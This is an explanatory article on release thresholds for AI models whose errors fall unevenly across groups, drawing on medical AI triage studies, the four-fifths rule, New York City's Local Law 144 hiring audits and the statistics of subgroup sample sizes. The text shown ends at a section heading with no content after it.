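# Release thresholds for AI models whose errors fall unevenly across groups

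## How a release gate works and how an average hides a concentrated failure

A release gate is a test with a stated pass mark that an AI model must meet before its developer releases it. The simplest pass mark is a maximum average error rate across all cases. A model can meet that mark and still fail one group of people many times more often than everyone else. Such a group is called a subgroup, meaning any part of the affected population for which testers count results separately, such as one sex, the speakers of one language, patients with a certain condition or the users of one hospital. Regulators, courts and statisticians were arguing over such differences long before language models existed, and much of what is known about writing a better gate comes from them.

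### Measurement, limit, decision, refusal

IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor, went through a complete gate. The designers of the clinical trial that measured its accuracy set the limits beforehand. The system had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, as Basu, Patel and colleagues report in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could have refused, then authorised it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic device in any field of medicine.

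The choice of measurement can settle the verdict by itself. For *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), researchers put a medical case to a language model in six languages, thirty times in each. The model rated the danger almost identically throughout, with average scores between 7.7 and 8.0. Yet it advised going to the emergency room in nine of the thirty English runs and in none of the Hindi ones. A gate on the severity score would find nothing wrong here, and a gate on the advice would find a large gap. (Thirty runs is a small sample: the Hindi result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.)

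When a limit is set matters as much as how high it is, because anyone who already knows the score can choose a limit just below it. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that, in companies adopting generative AI, the business owner, the model's owner and a separate risk function agree on two limits for each measure before they see any results. The first is the minimum score for using the model at all, and the second is the score at which the company may expand that use without extra controls.

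A release gate can have more than two outcomes. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing software agents, defines a gate as a rule that returns deploy, block or manual review, and sends inconclusive results to a human. Under the stricter rule in *RISED* (2026), a framework for health care, a model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values plausible given the test data) is on the right side of the limit. If the interval straddles the limit, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the testers need more data. IDx-DR's detection rate had an interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial's result against its 85% threshold would have been inconclusive under this rule.

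A release gate also needs someone who can say no. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to determine whether an AI system's "development or deployment should proceed", but its guidance, now under revision, doesn't specify who decides. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have largely kept the decision in-house. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the final word to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. Unlike the FDA's reviewers, people in those posts also answer for the company's business.

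### The error rates, from one table

Basu and colleagues ran their own test on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians, who did not see the AI output, judged whether each message described a hazard. The table compares their judgements with the flags from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
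|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the message | 53 | 252 | 305 |
| Model did not flag it | 112 | 1,583 | 1,695 |
| Total | 165 | 1,835 | 2,000 |

The base rate is the share of all messages that were hazards, 165 of 2,000, or 8%. The false negative rate is the share of hazards that the model missed, 112 of 165, or 68%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flagged, 252 of 1,835, or 14%. (Medical papers usually report sensitivity and specificity, which are 100% minus these two rates.) Precision is the share of flagged messages that were hazards, 53 of 305, or 17%. It depends heavily on the base rate. If half of all messages had been hazards, the same two error rates would have given a precision of 70%.

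Calibration applies to models that give a risk score. The scores are calibrated if, among cases scored at x%, about x% turn out positive. GPT-5.5 returned only flags in this test, but we can use the table to derive calibrated scores of 17% for every flagged message and 7% for every unflagged one, since 112 of the 1,695 unflagged messages were hazards. A tool with those scores would be well calibrated but would still give two-thirds of the hazards the lower score.

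Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many hazards a model misses. GPT-5.5 sorted 82% of the messages correctly while missing most of the hazards, and a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 92%. A limit on misses alone, however, doesn't restrict false alarms. One simple statistical classifier in the same study missed only 3% of hazards because it also flagged 91% of the harmless messages. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a milder trade-off, in which the chatbots that underrated fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms.

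For use without a physician, Basu and colleagues therefore required both error rates to be 20% or less. None of their 13 tools met this requirement, nor did any of 217 ensembles and 156 two-stage combinations. For use with a clinician checking every flagged message, they limited only the misses. A screening tool that missed 14.5% of hazards and flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages passed this test, so whether a tool passes depends on the use the gate is meant to permit.

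Comparisons between groups also need separate counts of false positives and false negatives. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, found accuracy within 3.5 points across three language groups. The false positive rates differed by 8 points, and the false negative rates differed in the other direction, so the two gaps partly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The 8-point gap depends on two wrong flags among twelve harmless items in the smallest group and may well be due to chance, but larger gaps could cancel in the same way.

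### A model that passes at 2%

Suppose a model sorts 100,000 messages that all describe real medical emergencies, so its only possible error is a false negative. The gate allows it to miss 3% of them.

| | Messages | Missed | False negative rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 45% |
| Group B | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% | 55% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 100% |

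The overall rate is an average weighted by group size: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.0%. The model passes with a third of its allowance unused. But group B sends a tenth of the messages and has more than half of the errors, and a person in it faces eleven times the risk of a person in group A. The weighting gives the least protection to the smallest groups. If a group sent only 2% of the messages, the model could miss all of its emergencies and still pass, as long as the error rate for everyone else stayed at 1%.

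These numbers are invented, but a study of medical imaging found the same pattern in real data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays and had a radiologist sort the fractures by type. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but, by these rates, nearly a third of the misses.

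In their other, worse example, a model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) scored a respectable 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on images without one. Chest drains are the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already treated, who made up 80% of the test cases, and worst on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the diagnosis.

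Newer work finds the same thing in groups that nobody had named in advance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search through a chest X-ray model's results that found a cluster of men with a high body mass index. For these men, the model was 89% accurate but caught about 10% (±10 percentage points) of the positive cases.

### Why errors come out uneven

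A gap between groups can have several causes, and they call for different repairs. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected gap between two groups, 0 and 1, into three differences:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N, for noise, is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. B, for bias in the statistical sense, is the error from using a type of model that fits a group's pattern badly. V, for variance, is the error from learning from one limited sample. More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only a new kind of information about each case reduces noise.

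Scarce data raises a group's error mainly through variance. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in all three datasets examined, an X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were fewer in the training data. This is a correlation, and older patients' X-rays may also be harder to read. Models don't always do worse on scarce groups. In a set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, images with metal implants were only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model did better on them than on the rest, presumably because metal is easy to see.

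Harder tasks have more noise. A faint fracture line, for example, gives any reader less to go on. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it gets more information or makes avoidable errors somewhere. A developer who cannot collect more data can therefore close the gap only by accepting a model that is worse than it could be for some people.

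Their analysis does not cover errors in the labels, the recorded answers from which a model learns. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments on medical image datasets in which a random quarter of the sick people in one group were relabelled as healthy. When a model could not easily tell the two groups apart from the images, its performance did not drop significantly, because it learned the right answer from the other group. When it could tell them apart, performance dropped mostly for the mislabelled group. A release gate may miss this problem entirely if the test set contains the same wrong labels, because each mislabelled sick patient whom the model wrongly clears counts as a correct answer, which makes the group's measured false negative rate too low.

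Different base rates produce a gap in error rates even with sound labels and plenty of data. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the predicted outcome was true for 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and the risk score was calibrated in both. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives. In triage, other things equal, if one group's messages describe emergencies less often, a larger share of its real emergencies will fall below the cut-off.

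The last cause is that people use the model in ways its testers did not try. GPT-5.5 caught 85% of the hazards in messages that physicians had scripted for Basu and colleagues, but only 32% of those in messages from real patients, who wrote more simply and colloquially. The scripted set had only 27 hazards, but a drop of that size is hard to explain by chance.

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied messages to an Indian maternal health service, where over 80% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters instead of the language's own script. Across the languages studied, models sorted the Latin-letter messages less well, and a gap remained when the researchers held the medical content constant. The gap was mainly in non-emergencies, of which four leading models of the time recognised 83% in native script and 67% in Latin letters. For emergencies, the figures were 67%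 and 65%. A gate that counted only missed emergencies would therefore have shown almost none of the gap, although people who typed in Latin letters got a clearly worse service.

### Three fields that have worked on the problem

Researchers in fairness theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, study which error rates can be equal across groups at the same time. The field's best-known theorems show that an imperfect model cannot equalize some combinations of error rates when base rates differ across groups. Anyone who writes a release gate therefore has to choose which error rates must be equal.

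The FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before anyone can sell them. Its practice is relevant to what makers must show about different kinds of patients before release and what conditions regulators can attach to a sale. Its work on pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, is also a rare example of a regulator moving towards a numerical limit on the difference between groups.

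The question of when a difference between groups requires an explanation, and which explanations are good enough, has been worked on longest in US employment law. The central idea there is adverse impact, a substantially worse outcome for one group under a rule that is neutral on its face. Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb for identifying it, the four-fifths rule, which compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. An employer may keep a test that has an adverse impact if it can show that the job justifies the test.

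## The four-fifths rule as a trigger for scrutiny

The four-fifths rule concerns only whether a difference between groups is large enough to need an explanation, not whether the explanation is good enough.

The law on adverse impact began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power admitted workers at a North Carolina plant to its best-paid departments only if they had a high school diploma or passed tests of intelligence and mechanical aptitude. Neither requirement was meant to measure whether someone could learn a particular job. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet the requirements, according to *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025). The Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees who had sued, because the requirements screened out far more Black workers and the company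 could not show a business need for them. The employees did not have to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

A tenfold gap was clearly large enough that an employer had to explain it. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, and three other federal agencies specified in the Uniform Guidelines how large a gap must be to require an explanation.

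### The rule and its exceptions

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from it divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. Under section 1607.4(D) of the guidelines, as printed by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies will generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not treat a higher ratio that way.

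Suppose 80 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 48 of the men and 12 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. The employer would have had to select 20 women for the ratio to exceed four-fifths.

A difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of one group from applying. A difference that violates the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

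An employer can't avoid the rule by not keeping records. If it keeps none and employs fewer people from a group than the local labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The agencies also look first at the whole selection process, and if its final result shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the separate steps. This "bottom line" policy only describes how the agencies use their discretion. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence for an employer whose test had an adverse impact at an earlier step.

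### Why a ratio needs a significance test

An impact ratio measures how large a difference is, but not how easily it could have arisen by chance. The usual check is the two-sample z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In the example, the employer selected 60 of 120 people, so p is 0.5. The bottom of the fraction is √[0.25 × (1/80 + 1/40)], or 0.097, so z is 0.30/0.097, or 3.1. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 500 times. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is more than 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance one time in 20.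 The Supreme Court has used a looser phrase, "two or three standard deviations".

The two tests can disagree:

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.50 | 3.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,750 of 10,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 | 3.5 | No | Yes |

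In the second row, selecting one more applicant from group B would have raised the ratio to 1 and changed the result. An employer filling exactly five places from two groups of ten cannot satisfy the rule, because the most even split possible is three to two.

The problem persists with somewhat larger numbers. If an employer selects 20 people at random from a pool of 50 men and 50 women, any split more lopsided than 11 to 9 breaks the four-fifths rule, which happens about 45% of the time. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also found in simulations that the rule often indicated adverse impact when there was no underlying difference between the groups.

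A result that isn't significant doesn't clear the employer either, since a test with ten applicants per group can reveal only a very large difference.
Adding up results over time helps. If the employer in the second row kept selecting at the same rates, z would reach 2 after 15 rounds of hiring.

The third row has the opposite problem. The ratio is comfortably above 0.8, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 250 more people from group B would have been selected at group A's rate. The z-test can't determine whether a gap of 2.5 percentage points matters in practice. Its result also depends on the number of applicants. With the same selection rates and only 1,000 applicants in each group, z would be 1.1. With a million in each group, a gap of 0.14 points would be significant. A significance test used alone would therefore flag large employers but not small ones for using the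 same procedure, whereas the ratio alone would often flag small employers because of chance.

### Where 80% came from and what it settles

The 80% figure came from California, where a panel of testing specialists advising the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission agreed on it in the early 1970s. The state put the test into its guidelines in 1972. Daniel Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* describes it as the product of two compromises. Some of those involved wanted a threshold of 70% and others wanted 90%. They would also have preferred to put a statistical test first, but few personnel offices could run one at the time, whereas any office could divide two percentages.

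Nobody derived the 80% threshold from the harm that a given difference between groups causes. That is a good reason not to copy it into a release gate for, say, medical triage without separately justifying it.

The rule also doesn't decide cases. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC calling it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.7 doesn't prove discrimination, because the employer can still justify its test. Employers aren't guaranteed safety at 0.85 either, since agencies can rely on the rule's exceptions and courts deciding private lawsuits aren't bound by the rule. The rule worked well as a way for officials with limited time to decide where to look first.

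The agencies that wrote the four-fifths rule have largely stopped investigating adverse impact. Paretti reports that the EEOC planned to close almost all charges based solely on adverse impact by the end of September 2025. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says that in 2026 the EEOC proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule. But Congress wrote liability for adverse impact into statute in 1991, so workers can still sue, and their lawyers need a way to show that a difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

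### Local Law 144: a ratio with no pass mark

New York City uses the four-fifths rule's calculation without its threshold. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

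The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Few employers hire half of their applicants, so this rate can miss a gap that appears only among the top scorers. The law sets no minimum for any of these ratios, so even a ratio of 0.3 does not violate it.

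The sample audit in the city's rules shows how ratios published without a significance test can mislead. White men have the highest selection rate, with 215 of 412 selected. Of the other 13 combinations of sex and race, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789, with 7 of 17 selected, but z is only 0.9, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Black men, with 95 of 226 selected, have a ratio of 0.806, just above the threshold, but their z is about 2.5. That z slightly overstates the evidence, because the highest of 14 rates is likely to be partly luck. Even so, a reader who looked only for ratios below 0.8 would flag the result for Native American women and miss the stronger evidence of a disparity for Black men. The auditor could also have omitted Native American women, since the rules allow the exclusion of any group that makes up less than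 2% of the data.

### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each company decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer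 has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but there is reason to doubt that these ratios are typical. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing reported that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers also have a financial reason to withhold low ratios. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year, whereas publishing a low ratio could help a plaintiff win a lawsuit for much more.

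Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because that study counted individual ratios, about 30 to a report, and an audit with that many has many chances to include a low one. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

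Missing data is a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known applicants from one group and 50% of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If 50 more applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's true rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, though the worst case is unlikely for every group at once. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure was 28%,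 which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as a test for bias. Missing records can count against an employer under the federal guidelines, whereas New York only requires the auditor to state how many people were left out.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the tool. The law permits "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers and kinds of job, so a reader couldn't tell how the tool had treated applicants to the employer that posted the audit. Pooling can also hide differences within particular jobs. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) covers a Stanford study that found tools can pass their audits while discriminating by race and role.

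### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The staff also reviewed the same 32 companies whose published audits the department had checked, and found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one.

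Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one of the test callers was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

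The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Better enforcement should produce more audits, and perhaps more honest ones, but it can't make an employer fix or withdraw a tool because of a low ratio, since the law doesn't require this. Forcing a change would take a lawsuit under a different law, brought by someone who had found the audit and knew how to read it.

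## Which groups to test and how much data each needs

Even a well-enforced audit can miss a disparity if the auditor combines results that should be analyzed separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by one vendor, pymetrics, to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommended some applicants, and the researchers think employers rejected most of the others.

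### What pooling hid

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The vendor's researchers had earlier published pooled results like these and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

The Uniform Guidelines apply to particular jobs, however, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They had enough data on Black applicants for 772 positions. In 136 of these, or 17.6%, the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. After they corrected for this, 82 positions remained, or 10.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain these 82, since the same procedure left only 4 of 877 positions with adverse impact against White applicants.

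The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,500 applications would have gone through. (Some accounts of the study get its figures wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but 31% of them applied to at least one of these positions. HR Dive reports that one algorithm screened every position, whereas the vendor had 555 models.)

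Pooling results across jobs hides gaps that run in opposite directions, because they cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Even grouping the positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of the disparities in the study.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in no single job. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants and another accepts 40%, with no difference between groups in either. If group A sends three-quarters of its applications to the first job and group B sends three-quarters to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, a ratio of 0.71. Results at a release gate therefore have to be counted separately for each group within each use.

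To prevent adverse impact, the vendor aimed to remove disparities from every model before a client used it. Outside researchers, whose work the vendor funded, confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built under that constraint. A likely reason this didn't always work is that job applicants differed from the people in the vendor's development data, but the study didn't test that explanation.

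About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and 974 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the disparities for this reason, though leaving out applicants whose race is unknown can move an adverse impact ratio in either direction. Their data covers one vendor's games from 2018 to 2022, so it isn't evidence about employers that now screen with language models. The researchers also couldn't measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs.

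### Errors that fall on the same people

An error rate counts decisions, so it's the same whether ten people each suffer one error or one person suffers ten. Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, although that group included only 522 people.

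One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so different models often used the same data. Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

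When 495 models each scored the same 939 applicants, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to far fewer jobs than that. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this matters less than it seems. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm, because a candidate whom one employer ranks second can be the next employer's first choice. Their argument is about who eventually gets a job, but the study measured only who got past the first screen. Their argument also depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so a medical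 model that repeatedly misses the same patients harms them without helping anyone else. A release gate for such a model should count the people it fails repeatedly as well as the failed cases.

### Combinations of traits

A model can also look fair on every trait and be unfair on their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a model that accepts only Black men and White women:

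| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then Black people with White people, finds no difference at all.

The number of groups grows very fast if every combination is tested. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three languages make 120 groups. A test set of 10,000 patient messages would contain an average of about 83 from each group. At the base rate that Basu and colleagues found, about seven of those 83 would describe a hazard.

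A release threshold cannot protect every possible group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They instead choose a family of groups in advance, each defined by a simple rule on traits such as race, sex and age, and require fairness for all of them. The family can be very large, and they prove that checking it is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods are often enough. The auditor trains a second model to predict, from the protected traits alone, whom the first model will treat badly. If the second model succeeds, its rule describes a badly treated group. Kearns and colleagues used this approach on a dataset about US communities that included 18 protected traits.

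This definition multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population and limits the product. A gap of 50 points in a group that makes up 1% of the population then counts the same as a gap of 1 point in a group that makes up half of it. This makes statistical sense, because nobody can measure a tiny group precisely, but it is a drawback for release gates because, like the overall average, it gives the smallest groups the least protection.

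Finer groups can also make a disparity look worse than it is. In the pymetrics data, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 26% for Black applicants overall. But the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black applicants overall, 53.0% against 52.5%. Their average impact ratio was lower, 0.80 against 0.84, because the ratio compares each group with the most recommended one. Splitting applicants by sex as well as race produced a larger number of smaller groups, and the highest rate among many small groups is usually higher, partly by chance. An error limit that doesn't depend on the best group avoids this problem.

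### Groups that nobody labelled

Testers can only compare groups that they have recorded, and the recorded traits may not be the ones that affect the model's performance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* studied a model for recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. It used one of the most thoroughly labelled medical datasets available, with over 80 recorded factors for 223,228 images.

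A clustering algorithm sorted similar images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions, its internal representation of each image, and a second representation from a general-purpose image model. The share of enlarged hearts that the model caught ranged from 39% to 60% across the labelled groups, such as women or patients over 60, and from 10% to 98% across the clusters.

Part of that wider range comes from the method. The model's own predictions helped to define the clusters, and one cluster consists largely of images that the model classified as positive, so it has few missed cases and many false alarms. But the model was also worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in some clusters than in others. Its scores on this ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, where random guessing would score 0.5.

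The clusters had more to do with how the hospital took the X-ray, for example from the front or the side, than with who the patient was. Sex had a mild influence on five clusters, and only one ethnic category was significantly associated with any. The recorded factors did not explain some differences between clusters. For example, the share of enlarged hearts caught differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters whose images showed support devices such as tubes.

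For language models, a tester can ask people to judge whether two errors belong to the same group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of comments whose toxicity a model misjudged, and used an algorithm to choose which errors to show an annotator. For several groups, the algorithm did nearly as well with 2–10% of the labels as with all of them.

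A search of this kind will always find a worst group, even in a model whose errors are random. The tester therefore needs to search one part of the data and measure the suspected group's error rate on another part, or on new cases. A search that finds no gap is weak evidence of fairness, because it can miss real gaps. *FairTree* (2026), which describes another search method, compared two statistical tests on the same simulated data, and one almost never detected moderate gaps that the other often found.

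### How many cases a group needs

If a model makes no errors in a test, the tester can still put an upper limit on its true error rate. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. With no errors in 300 cases, the 95% confidence bound (the highest error rate still compatible with the data at that confidence level) is therefore about 1%. The same bound requires about 470 cases if there is one error and about 630 if there are two.

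*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, also applies the rule of three to subgroups. If only 60 of a trial's 3,000 patients were over 80, a side effect that no patient in the trial had could still affect up to 5% of people over 80.

Only the relevant cases count toward a group's sample size, which for a false negative rate means real emergencies. If 8% of a group's messages are emergencies, a tester needs about 3,750 messages from that group to get 300 emergencies. If the group sends 2% of all messages, a random sample would need about 190,000 messages to include that many. The tester can avoid this by sampling more heavily from small groups or by having experts write cases. Written cases can be misleading, however, as GPT-5.5's much better results on scripted messages show.

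The cases must also be independent. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares detection rates by race in a diabetes dataset. Two of the groups had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, but from only 38 and 24 patients. Similarly, ten messages reworded thirty times each are closer to ten cases than to 300.

Comparing two groups takes far more data than putting a limit on one. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

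n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 cases per group. For 10% and 20%, which have the same ratio, it gives about 200. A doubled risk is therefore hardest to detect when errors are rare, and the errors that matter most in a release decision usually are rare. The gap between 1% and 11% in the invented triage example would need only about 85 cases per group, so a small test can at least find the worst failures.

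If a group is too small, no result for it can be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this minimum size. If a model rejects half of all applicants, rejecting all four members of a group isn't significant, because that would happen by chance one time in 16. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, even rejecting all 28 members of a group falls just short of significance. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected the same artificial gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120.

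Common formulas for confidence intervals also fail in small groups. The simplest, the Wald interval, takes its width from the observed error rate, so if a test finds no errors, the width is zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that such intervals miss the true value too often. For some measures, *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for subgroup comparisons, switches to a better formula when a group has 50 cases or fewer.

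### Twenty groups, twenty chances of a false alarm

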